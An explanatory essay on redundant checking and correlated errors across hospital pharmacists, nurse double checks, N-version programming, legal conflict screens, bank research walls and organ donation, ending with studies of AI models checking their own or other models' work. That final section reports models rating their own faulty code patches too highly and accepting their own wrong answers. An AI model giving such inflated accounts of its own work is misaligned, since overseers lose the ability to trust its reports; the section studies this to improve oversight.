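To estimate how many errors a checker misses, someone has to search the same orders again. In *Methodological variability in detecting prescribing errors when evaluating computerised physician order entry*, Dean Franklin, Birch and colleagues (2009) compared four ways of finding errors on one British surgical ward. Over four weeks the ward pharmacist found 48 errors, a later review of patients' records found 93, and the other two methods found one between them. After the ward began ordering drugs by computer, the pharmacist found 30 and the review 105. The pharmacist caught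 36% of the known errors before the change and 24% after it. The true shares were probably lower, because all four methods could have missed some errors.

The methods hardly overlapped. In the first period they made 142 detections of 135 different errors, so at most seven errors were found more than once. The pharmacist therefore found no more than about 8% of the errors that the record review found. If she had caught the same share of all errors, there would have been around 640, equal to about half the orders on the ward, which seems far too many. It's more likely that the pharmacist and the reviewers were good at noticing different kinds of error, in which case their detections would be negatively correlated and each would complement the other well. The reviewers may also have had trouble spotting errors that the pharmacist had already fixed.

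More serious errors aren't necessarily easier to catch. Auditors at two Sydney teaching hospitals found 539 prescribing errors that were likely to harm a patient, according to *What are incident reports telling us*. Staff, including doctors, nurses and pharmacists, had detected only 22% of them and had filed incident reports on about seven.

A pharmacist also can't catch errors in prescriptions she never sees. In *Resolution rate of prescribing errors after advice from a specialised hospital pharmacist*, a 2025 hospital study, pharmacy technicians passed on only 1.3% of 145,574 prescriptions for a pharmacist to check. The pharmacists found 448 errors, or 0.3% of all prescriptions, compared with 10.5% in Tully and Buchan's hospital. The two hospitals may have counted errors differently, but much of the gap is probably because the pharmacists saw so few of the prescriptions. Of the errors that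 the researchers followed up, 94% were resolved after the pharmacists gave advice.

Pharmacists can also prevent errors by working alongside doctors. *A new approach on assessing clinical pharmacists' impact on prescribing errors* reports that on one surgical intensive care unit, prescribing errors affected 14.1% of monitored medications before clinical pharmacists joined, 5.1% in the first of two later phases, and 3.3% in the second. Errors also fell within the first later phase, from 348 in its first part to 274 in its second, which suggests that the doctors were learning from the pharmacists' corrections. The large drop is encouraging, though a before-and-after comparison on one unit can't rule out other causes.

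### Two nurses at the bedside

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a risky drug before a patient receives it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a review by Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues, found thirteen studies of this practice, but only three were of good quality. One of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the thirteen studies measured harm to patients. Only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

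Even if a second checker does reduce errors, the reduction may be small. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses when two nurses checked and 2.98 when one did, a difference of about one error in every 1,160 doses.

An observational study at a children's hospital in Sydney shows why the benefit of a second check can be hard to find. Observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these doses, with detailed instructions that neither nurse should tell the other what to expect.

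| What nurses did when policy required an independent double check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The error rate was 72 per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without. Both rates were high because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. There were too few independent checks to compare with primed ones, so the study is evidence only about primed checks. These appear to have made very little difference to the error rate, although they took up about 133 hours of nurses' time a day across the hospital.

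Double checks did seem to help when they were optional. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of the remaining 1,577 doses, and made 29 errors per 100 doses with a check and 37 without. Perhaps a colleague checks more carefully when a nurse asks for help because she is unsure than when a rule requires the check. But nurses also did more optional checks when they weren't doing other tasks at the same time, and the researchers' adjustments for such differences may not have fully removed their effect.

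*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, a low sense of risk and the lack of a second nurse among the main obstacles to proper double-checking. But even a check that does take place can fail. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and didn't notice the error.

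The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient-safety organisation, responded to the review by Koyama and colleagues with *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, which argues for using independent checks selectively. At the time, neither side could cite a good test of independent checks.

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised trial published in March 2026, compared the two methods using 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. Pairs of nurses prepared drugs in two-hour simulations with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes both checking independently. Single nurses caught 66.3% of the errors and pairs caught 77.7%. If the two nurses' misses had been statistically independent, the pairs should have caught about 89%. The shortfall corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between their misses,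 provided that each nurse was as careful in a pair as alone.

In the trial, nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73.0% of errors alone and 67.0% in pairs. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but correlation between the two nurses' misses can't explain a lower rate in pairs, because even at a correlation of 1 a pair catches as many errors as one of its members would alone. In a more direct measure of effort, early-career nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they went first in a pair and knew that a colleague would check after them. Experienced nurses caught 63.2% of errors alone and 82.5% in pairs, which implies a correlation of only about 0.2.

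### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers once hoped that software checks would be more independent than human ones, because programs don't get tired or trust a colleague's judgement. In N-version programming, separate teams write a program from the same specification. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer or, if there are only two, goes into a safe state when they disagree. Swedish railways used two programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the results differed. If both programs made the same mistake, the results would match and the check would not turn the signals red.

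In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of another program that had already passed several million tests.

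Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. One of the Virginia programs failed 323 times, and a particular Irvine program failed in all the same cases. By chance, those two should have failed together less than once in the whole experiment.

Some of the students made the same subtle mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, the angle at the chosen point can be either 0 or 180 degrees, and tested for only one. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the students' knowledge, not to the specification.

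About half the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests remove most random slips but leave the misconceptions that many people share. If so, improving each checker separately may make their remaining errors more alike.

Correlation also matters more when failures are rare. Suppose two programs each fail once in 1,000 cases. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same case once in a million, but with a correlation of just 0.05, both fail 51 times in a million. A correlation low enough to be acceptable in a hospital pharmacy could therefore invalidate the safety case for a nuclear reactor.

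Still, the experiment is good evidence that a second program is worth having. By the published counts, an average program failed about 702 times in a million cases, and an average pair failed together about 13 times. That is far more than the roughly 0.4 expected if failures were independent, but the second program cut undetected failures by a factor of more than fifty. A majority vote of all 27 programs would have been right every time, because no more than eight ever failed together.

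The experiment covered one fairly small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, but the one with the most experience of this type of software also shared several faults with others. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. Writing every program several times is expensive, so the method was used mostly in safety-critical systems. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people are experimenting with it again because language models make extra versions cheap, though versions from a single model may share more faults than those written by 27 students.

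### When an extra checker makes things worse

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires* (2007), sets out Sagan's three reasons:

- An added part can cause a failure that brings down the whole system. A spare engine helps an aircraft if another one stops, but it could also catch fire. Likewise, a new guard may be working for the terrorists, much as an extra clerk may join a fraud.
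- Guards may relax because they expect someone else to act, which Sagan calls social shirking.
- People who feel better protected may take bigger risks.

Social shirking is the most relevant of these to honest checkers, and the trial seems to have found it among early-career nurses. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examines the numbers Sagan used to illustrate it. In Sagan's example, a single guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn thinks it is more plausible that each new guard lowers the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each assumption.

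| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard (Sagan) | Each loses 15% per added guard (Bunn) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Under Sagan's assumption, a third guard does slight harm and six guards are useless. Under Bunn's, the first few extra guards help and later ones make little difference. Bunn points out that nobody had published data on how much guards shirk. A larger force could also make each guard more reliable, since guards who expect to be hopelessly outnumbered may run away. Sagan was warning against adding guards without thinking, and did not claim that more guards always do harm.

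The joint-miss formula shows roughly how much shirking it takes for a second checker to do harm. Suppose a nurse working alone misses 10% of errors. If two nurses miss errors independently, each would have to miss more than about 32% before the pair did worse than one nurse alone. At a correlation of 0.5, the pair does worse once each nurse misses just over 17%. A small loss of effort can therefore cancel the benefit of a second checker if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

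Sagan's argument is strongest when checkers know about each other, errors are rare, and nobody can tell afterwards who missed one. It has little force for Knight and Leveson's programs, because a program runs the same way whether or not another version is running. It is also weaker when each person is responsible for a separate part of the work. For example, a pharmacist who is responsible for drug interactions can't assume that the nurse will check them.

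Bunn recommended mock attacks to find out how guard forces of different sizes perform. A hospital could similarly plant harmless errors in routine work and record which nurses catch each one. It would learn how often each nurse misses an error and how often two nurses miss the same one. Nurses would also have less reason to leave the checking to a colleague if they knew their supervisor would see their individual results.

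## Divided loyalties and information barriers in law, finance and transplantation

A professional who tries to serve both sides of a dispute will fail one of them, however careful she is, because the sides want opposite results. Two nurses who check the same syringe don't face this conflict, since both want the same result.

Suppose two business partners, Anna and Ben, are splitting up and ask one lawyer to negotiate for both. If Anna confides that she must sell her share by June, the lawyer knows something that would help her bargain for Ben. Even if neither client has a secret, looking for a clause that raises Ben's share means working against Anna. The easiest way for the lawyer to stay fair is not to look for advantages for either client, so both may get less work than they paid for.

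An information barrier is a set of rules and access limits that stop information passing between parts of an organisation. It can protect Anna's secret, but it can't make anyone work harder for Ben.

### Why two partisans can find more than one neutral investigator

A court could pay one neutral person to look for evidence on both sides instead of letting each side hire a lawyer. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue that this person may have too little reason to search.

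In their model, a judge can decide for either side or compromise. Each side may have evidence in its favour, but finding it takes work that the judge can't observe, so she can reward investigators only according to the decision she reaches. She decides for one side if evidence turns up for that side alone, and compromises if it turns up for both or neither.

Suppose searching for evidence for one side takes $1,200 of work and succeeds 40% of the time. A neutral investigator can't get a bonus for a compromise, because he could then earn it by doing nothing, so he gets it when the judge favours either side. If he searches one side, he has a 40% chance of the bonus. If he searches both, his chance is only 48% (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), because evidence for one side cancels evidence for the other. The second search adds only 8 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $15,000 to justify another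 $1,200 of work. At that bonus, he collects $7,200 on average for $2,400 of work.

Now suppose there are two partisans, and each gets a bonus only if her side wins. Each wins 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6), so a $5,000 bonus covers her costs. Together they collect $2,400 on average, a third of what the neutral investigator costs.

More generally, if a search costs K and succeeds with probability x, the smallest bonuses that work are:

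neutral investigator: K / (x(1 − 2x))

each partisan: K / (x(1 − x))

The bonus needed to make the neutral investigator search both sides grows without limit as x approaches 50%, and above 50% no bonus is enough. If he searches one side first and finds something, his incentives are even worse, because a second discovery would lose him the bonus he was about to earn.

The argument assumes that the judge cannot pay directly for evidence. But *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper, allows payment for both information and decisions, and still finds that partisans cost less than impartial agents. A more serious limitation is that real investigators may care about the truth or their reputation, and so look for evidence on both sides without a bonus. Partisans also have a reason to hide evidence that hurts their side. This does little damage if the opponent can find that evidence, but a tenant with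 no lawyer, facing a landlord with a good one, is exposed to the system's bias without getting its main benefit.

### When a lawyer may not act

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most US states have adopted with changes. The rules protect a current client more strongly than a former one.

| | Current client | Former client |
|---|---|---|
| When the lawyer may not oppose the client | In any matter, even an unrelated one | In the same matter or a substantially related one |
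| Whose consent removes the bar | Both clients', in writing | The former client's, in writing |
| When consent is not enough | One client is making a claim against the other in the same case, or the lawyer can't reasonably expect to serve both well | The lawyer's duties to the former client would seriously weaken her work for the new one |

Under Rule 1.7, a lawyer who is handling a company's tax dispute can't sue the company for an injured customer unless both clients agree. Even if she knows nothing about the injury, the company would find it hard to trust a lawyer who was suing it. The rule also applies without a lawsuit if there is a serious risk that the lawyer's other duties or her own interests will limit what she does for a client. Anna and Ben's lawyer would have to consider that risk before taking the work. According to comments in the North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 1.10 Imputation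 of Conflicts of Interest*, some conflicts are so severe that even informed consent can't cure them.

A former client no longer needs the lawyer's effort, so Rule 1.9 mainly protects what he told her. She may oppose him in an unrelated case but may not use his confidences against him in it.

Rule 1.10 then extends one lawyer's conflict to everyone in her firm, which lawyers call imputation. According to the text in Criminal Defense Wiki's *American Bar Association Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2010), no lawyer in a firm may knowingly take a client whom any colleague, practising alone, would have to refuse under Rule 1.7 or 1.9. Colleagues share fees and files, and a client can't know what they tell each other. The rule makes an exception for some purely personal conflicts. For example, if one lawyer can't bring herself to defend a tobacco company, a colleague who doesn't share her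 objection may do it.

### Seven hours of work for the other side

Without other exceptions, imputation would make it very hard for lawyers to change jobs. A lawyer at a large firm may have learned something about hundreds of clients, and any new employer would have to give up every related case against those clients.

In 2009 a federal court in Massachusetts considered such a move in *O'Donnell v. Robert Half International*, a class action that employees had brought against the staffing company over wages and hours. A junior lawyer had spent 7.2 hours on the company's defence before changing firms.

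Under the ABA's rules, the lawyer can't work for the employees, because it is the same case. If the lawyer's new firm represents them, imputation bars everyone else there too. But since 2009 the ABA has let the firm keep the case if it promptly screens the lawyer. The lawyer must take no part in the case and receive no share of its fee. The firm must notify the former client in writing and confirm on request that it is complying with the screening rules. It can use a screen regardless of how much the lawyer worked on the case or learned about it.

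Massachusetts has a stricter rule, under which a screen is enough only if the lawyer had no substantial involvement in the case and has no substantial material information about it (Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly, *Mid engagement conflicts lateral hires firm mergers*, 2020). The court decided that 7.2 hours was not substantial involvement, but the lawyer had learned substantial information about the defence strategy, so a screen alone was not enough.

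That distinction seems sensible, since a lawyer can learn more about a defence in one strategy meeting than in a month of sorting documents. Robert Half also couldn't have inspected a screen inside its opponents' law firm. But under the stricter rule, clients who did nothing wrong may lose a lawyer who knows their case.

States still disagree about screens. New York amended its rule to accept them for some lawyers who change firms, partly because critics thought automatic imputation was too harsh, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Attorney Professional Forum*. An ethics opinion in the Illinois State Bar Association's *Rule 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest* allows a firm to screen a lawyer who joins it but not to screen existing members from each other's conflicts.

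The Illinois position makes sense because a screen can only keep information confidential. That is all the former client of a newly hired lawyer needs. Two current clients on opposite sides also need the firm's effort, and a screen doesn't change the fact that the firm earns fees from both.

### Barriers inside a bank

A large bank can't turn away every client whose interests oppose another's. It may advise one company on a secret takeover while its brokers trade shares in the target. Banks therefore put advisers and brokers in separate offices, restrict access to files and have compliance staff supervise contact between the two groups. The traditional name for such a barrier is a Chinese wall.

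In 1989 David Brewer and Michael Nash published a formal model of the idea for computers. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, describes the model's setting as a firm of consultants who handle their clients' confidential information. In the model, the files a person may open depend on what she has already read, whereas ordinary permissions are set in advance.

The model groups files by company, and groups competing companies into conflict classes. A consultant may open a company's file if she has already read about that company, or if she has read about none of its competitors. The University of Texas at Austin's *The Chinese Wall Policy* uses car makers and banks as two of its classes. Here is how the rule would treat a new consultant's requests:

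| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ford | Allowed | She has read nothing yet |
| Bank of America | Allowed | She has read about no other bank |
| GM | Refused | She has read about Ford |
| Another Ford file | Allowed | She has already read about Ford |
| Wells Fargo | Refused | She has read about Bank of America |

The consultant could have started with GM, but once she chose Ford she lost access to GM and Chrysler. A firm that advises all three car makers therefore needs at least three consultants.

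Secrets could still leak through a shared client. Suppose a colleague has read about GM and Bank of America, as the rule allows. If the first consultant copies Ford's plans into a Bank of America file, her colleague can read them. Brewer and Nash therefore added a rule that someone who can read one company's confidential files may not write in another company's.

This closes the leak, but it also means that a consultant who has read about both Ford and Bank of America can no longer write in either company's files. Sandhu solves this by treating the person and her login sessions separately. She can log in to work on Ford, write her report, and then log in again for Bank of America. The computer stops each session from mixing the two, which protects against a faulty or malicious program. The system still relies on the consultant not to carry Ford's plans across in her head.

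The model also assumes that competition sorts companies into separate groups. A car maker that owns a bank competes with other car makers and with other banks, but those car makers don't compete with those banks. *Chinese Wall Security Policy Model* reports that Brewer and Nash's proof had a major flaw, which T. Y. Lin pointed out in the same year. The remedy is to list the pairs of companies that conflict instead of putting each company in a single class. Such a list could limit what AI agents read when they act for opposed parties.

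### Analysts who recommended their bank's clients

Investment banks employ analysts who tell investors which shares to buy. The banks also earn fees as underwriters, by helping companies sell new shares to the public. Companies prefer an underwriter whose analyst will praise them, so a bank with an honest analyst can lose a client, much as an accounting firm with an honest auditor can lose consulting fees.

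*Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) describes the pressure on analysts, who could earn bonuses two to four times as large if they helped to win underwriting business. According to the Wall Street Journal, an internal Morgan Stanley memo proposed a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

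Michaely and Womack followed 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. In the year after each offering, analysts at the lead underwriter issued 112 new "buy" recommendations and analysts elsewhere issued 102. The table compares the shares' average returns with those of companies of similar size.

| Period | Recommended by the underwriter's analyst | Recommended by another analyst |
|---|---|---|
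| 30 trading days before | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around the recommendation | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| One year from the recommendation | −5.3% | +13.1% |

Investors who followed the advice of underwriters' analysts did 18 percentage points worse over the year than those who followed other analysts, even though underwriters study a company closely before they sell its shares. The underwriters' analysts also tended to recommend shares that had been falling, which is consistent with trying to support the price. Investors were somewhat sceptical of these recommendations, but not nearly enough.

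Michaely and Womack found that at 12 of 14 large banks, share recommendations did better when the bank had not underwritten the shares. Because they compared each bank with itself, differences in analysts' skill between banks can't explain the gap.

The analysts may still have been sincere. A company is likely to choose the bank that thinks most highly of it, and an analyst who has spent weeks helping to sell a company may come to believe in it. If so, ethics training would do little good, as with auditors who don't notice their own bias. Information barriers wouldn't have solved the problem either, because the analysts could tell what would please the bankers without any confidential information from them. Michaely and Womack note that close links between analysts and bankers could bias recommendations without breaching the Chinese wall.

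### The 2003 settlement

The collapse of internet shares in 2000 made the problem a public scandal. In April 2003 ten large banks settled with regulators for about $1.4 billion, without admitting or denying the charges. Two more banks joined in 2004. The terms, set out in the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003), addressed analysts' pay as well as their access to information:

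- Banks had to separate their research and investment banking departments physically.
- Bankers could no longer influence analysts' pay, job reviews or choice of companies to cover.
- Analysts could no longer help to pitch for underwriting business.
- For five years, each bank had to offer customers research from at least three independent firms.

Industry regulators introduced similar but less demanding rules for all banks at around the same time.

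Comparing recommendations before and after 2003 isn't enough to measure the settlement's effect, because the share of "buy" ratings had been falling since the middle of 2000 (Barber, Trueman and colleagues, 2006, *Buys, holds, and sells*). But researchers can compare the banks that joined the settlement with those that didn't.

*Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Larocque, 2017) summarises such a comparison, which Larocque made with Shane Corwin and Michael Stegemoller using recommendations from 1998 to 2009. They measured how much more favourable an analyst was than the median analyst covering the same shares, and whether this depended on the analyst's bank doing business with the company. The bias towards clients fell by as much as 81% at the 12 banks in the settlement but stayed strong at other banks. The remaining bias at the 12 banks seems to have come from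 analysts who had worked there before the settlement, while new analysts showed none.

Larocque attributes the difference to punishment, which made biased research more costly for the 12 banks in the settlement. That is plausible, but the settlement also separated their departments more strictly than the general rules did, so the comparison can't show whether the punishment or the stricter rules worked.

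Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that recommendations as a whole became less informative to investors after the reforms. Optimistic ratings became rarer and more informative, but neutral and pessimistic ratings became more common and less informative. They also found that analysts were no longer more likely to be optimistic about their bank's clients, though they were still reluctant to be pessimistic about them. This looks more encouraging than Larocque's result for the other banks. Larocque and her colleagues counted work on bond sales and mergers as well as share sales, which may have let them find bias that narrower measures of a bank's clients miss.

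The settlement's special restrictions have now ended. In June 2025, Piper Sandler and Stifel asked a court to free them from rules they called "onerous" (Stempel, 2025, *Two investment banks seek freedom from US SEC analyst research settlement*). In December, the SEC agreed to end the remaining restrictions for all the banks still covered. The SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) gives as one reason a 2015 rule by FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, that covers the same conflicts. The court has since approved the change.

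Arthur Levitt, who as SEC chairman had tried to restrict auditors' consulting in 2000, objected. He was particularly concerned about losing the requirement for a chaperone whenever analysts and bankers talked. Cook replies in *Time to Move On* that FINRA's rule still requires information barriers and keeps bankers away from analysts' pay, and that it applies to more than 250 other firms. He also points out that the settlement didn't stop analysts at several of the original banks from improperly seeking business in a share sale planned in 2014.

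Cook runs FINRA, so he is defending his own organisation's rule. Larocque's data end in 2009, six years before that rule, so they can't show whether it works better than the general rules it replaced. The rule may also change, because FINRA lists "streamlining" the research rules among its priorities in its October 2026 agenda.

### Declaring death and recovering organs

Organ donation can divide a doctor's loyalty between a dying patient and the people who need that patient's organs. Doctors may not cause a donor's death by taking organs. When a donor is expected to die because the heart stops, the family first agrees to end life support, and the medical team then waits. The organs deteriorate quickly, and they usually become unusable if the patient takes more than an hour or two to die. A doctor thinking about the recipients would have a reason to hope for a quick death, and perhaps to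 declare it a little early.

In the United States, the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, a model law that the states have adopted in various versions, bars the doctor who determines the time of death from removing or transplanting the donor's organs. The national transplant network's policy also bars the recovery team and staff of the organisation that arranges donations from declaring death or managing the patient's comfort care. After the heart stops, the patient must be watched for five minutes in case it starts again.

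Separating the teams protects the patient only if the people looking after him do their own job properly. In July 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced the results of an investigation into the organisation that arranges donations in Kentucky and nearby areas, now called Network for Hope. Investigators examined 351 cases in which donation was authorised but did not go ahead. They found concerning features in 103, including 73 in which patients showed neurological signs that should have ruled out donation. At least 28 patients may not have been dead when the procurement process began.

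That process starts with tests and preparations well before surgery, so the figures don't mean that surgeons removed organs from 28 living people. Investigators looked only at donations that had stopped, so the figures also can't show how common such failures were among all donors. The sample would exclude any patient whose signs of life went unnoticed and whose donation went ahead.

HHS blamed poor neurological assessments, weak coordination with hospital staff, questionable consent and mistakes about the cause of death, particularly after drug overdoses. It also said the organisation had failed to follow the five-minute rule, but it did not accuse recovery surgeons of declaring patients dead. The separation of roles may have held when death was declared, while the pressure to proceed built up earlier, when staff were deciding who could be a donor. Federal rules adopted in 2020 judge these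 organisations partly by how many donors they produce, which gives them a motive to proceed, although HHS didn't say this caused the failures.

HHS ordered Network for Hope to let any staff member halt a donation over safety concerns. A nurse who sees a patient move can then stop the donation without persuading the person in charge. In August 2026 HHS began to decertify the organisation, saying that it had not improved enough. Network for Hope planned to appeal and said it had complied with policies, according to News Radio 570 WWNC's *RFK Jr. Decertifies Kentucky Organ Donation Group* (2026). The organisation serves nearly seven million people, and it was unclear who would replace it, James (2026) reported in *As Kentucky organ donation nonprofit faces disqualification, uncertainty lingers*.

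### When disclosure makes advice worse

Where roles are not separated, the usual alternative is to disclose the conflict. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar, which they saw only briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers who could look more closely sent them a suggested figure. Some advisers were also paid for the volunteer's accuracy, while others earned more if the volunteer guessed too high.

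| Adviser's pay depended on | Average advice | Volunteers' average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | About $16 | About $14 |
| A high guess, without disclosure | About $20 | About $17 |
| A high guess, with disclosure | About $24 | About $18 |

Volunteers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, by about $6 instead of $3. But the advisers had raised their figures by $4, so the guesses still went up. Disclosure left the volunteers with less money and the advisers with more.

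Cain and his colleagues suggest that advisers may have exaggerated because they expected volunteers to discount their advice, or because they felt that giving fair warning entitled them to put their own interests first. In later experiments, Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people sometimes followed advice they distrusted because refusing would have seemed like an accusation. This pressure was weaker when they could decide in private or when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure.

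Other researchers found that the result depends on the setting. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters (2013) found that disclosure neither helped nor hurt in a different advice game. Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt (2010) found less harm when advisers dealt with the same people repeatedly and so had reputations to protect. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) found that disclosure helped when investors could also punish a biased adviser, even at some cost to themselves. In experiments by Sah and Loewenstein (2014), advisers who could avoid a conflict often did so if they would otherwise have to disclose it.

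The original experiment is therefore a poor guide to a family doctor or a stockbroker with regular customers. It is probably a better guide to a patient who meets a surgeon once, can't judge the advice and would find it awkward to ask for a second opinion. A lawyer's client is better protected than these patients and customers, because the lawyer must conclude that she can serve both clients properly before she asks for consent, and the client can refuse.

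## One AI model that does the work and checks it

When one instance of an AI model checks another's work, it earns no fee for approving it. But the two instances may make the same mistakes, so the checker could miss the other's errors.

Suppose a hospital uses one instance of a model to draft prescriptions from patients' notes and another instance of the same model to screen each draft before it goes to the pharmacy. In this example, with invented numbers, the drafting instance gets 200 of 10,000 prescriptions (2%) wrong. The screening instance would get the same share wrong if it did the drafting, and it overlooks an error whenever it would have got that prescription wrong itself. The joint-miss formula gives the number of wrong prescriptions that pass the screen.

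| Correlation between the two instances' errors | Wrong prescriptions that pass, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 82 |
| 0.8 | 161 |
| 1 | 200 |

Two instances don't always give identical answers, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. One run in a hundred might write "daily" for a drug that patients take once a week, and another run would probably catch the error. But if the model's training data contained no warning against combining two drugs, neither instance will flag the combination, however often the hospital repeats the screen. The correlation between the instances' errors will be low if most are random slips and high if most come from gaps in what the model learned.

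### Moving the work to a new conversation

The easiest way to have a model check its own work is to ask it in the same conversation. Programmers often do this with coding agents, which write a change to a program and then report whether the change is correct.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested how well models check their own work. They had models write patches (code changes) to fix real software problems and asked them to rate each patch's correctness on a ten-point scale. Tests then showed which patches worked.

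The researchers measured the ratings using AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

| Where the model saw its own patch | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| In a new conversation, supplied by the user | 0.99 | 1% |
| In its own earlier turn | 0.92 | 8% |
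| In the same turn as the rating | 0.89 | 11% |

The ratings got worse mainly because models scored their own faulty patches too highly. Scores for working patches changed less. Letting a model reason more didn't reliably help. When a model rated patches that another model had written, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the patch appeared in the rating model's own earlier turn. A developer who tests a checker only on other people's code could therefore miss the problem.

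Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. Average security-risk ratings usually changed by no more than half a point out of ten when the instructions named a different author. The bias depends on where the work appears in the conversation, so developers can avoid it by pasting the work into a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple conversations, so the effect could be larger or smaller in an agent's long working session.

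A new conversation doesn't always help this much. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, asked a model to find errors planted in code and documents it had generated. Its reviews scored 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original one, on a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. The difference could easily be due to chance. Finding an unknown number of errors in a document is also a different task from rating a patch, and it seems harder, given the low scores.

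Starting a new conversation also can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested six small open models on questions about medical images, such as which side of the body an abnormality is on. Each model answered the questions, and then a fresh instance of the same model judged the answers. The fresh instances accepted 71% of the wrong answers.

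All six models were also more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, although they were not told who had written each answer. The odds of accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it was the model's own. At those ratios, a model that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

Hiding the original answer made little difference. A fresh instance that answered from scratch still repeated the original error, or gave an answer compatible with it, 79% of the time. Hiding the first answer keeps it from influencing the check, but the fresh instance can still make the same error on its own. The models in this study were much weaker than the best current ones, which would probably accept fewer wrong answers. But stronger models have gaps too, and a fresh instance of the same model will share them.

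### Errors that different models share

The hospital could instead screen its prescriptions with another company's model. How much this helps depends on how different the two models' errors are.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard, HELM, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, run by the company Hugging Face, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

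These percentages matter most when the screening model works out its own prescription and compares it with the draft. Suppose both models get the same 100 prescriptions wrong. If they always choose different wrong drugs, the mismatch will send all 100 to a pharmacist, but if they choose the same wrong drug in 60 cases, those 60 will pass. The percentages are different from the correlation in the joint-miss formula, which depends on how often both models err, whether or not they make the same error.

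Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed on more wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed on more wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues did not establish why, but they pointed to evidence that different models represent information internally in similar ways. Similar training data may also contribute. Another possible reason is that accurate models make few random mistakes, so more of their remaining errors are on questions with one especially plausible wrong answer. Knight and Leveson suggested something similar about programs that had already passed their tests. Some of the shared answers marked wrong may be correct, because two good models will also agree when the answer key is wrong.

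Adding more models runs into the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges that each classified the same 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. If n judges have an average correlation of r, they are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

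n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)
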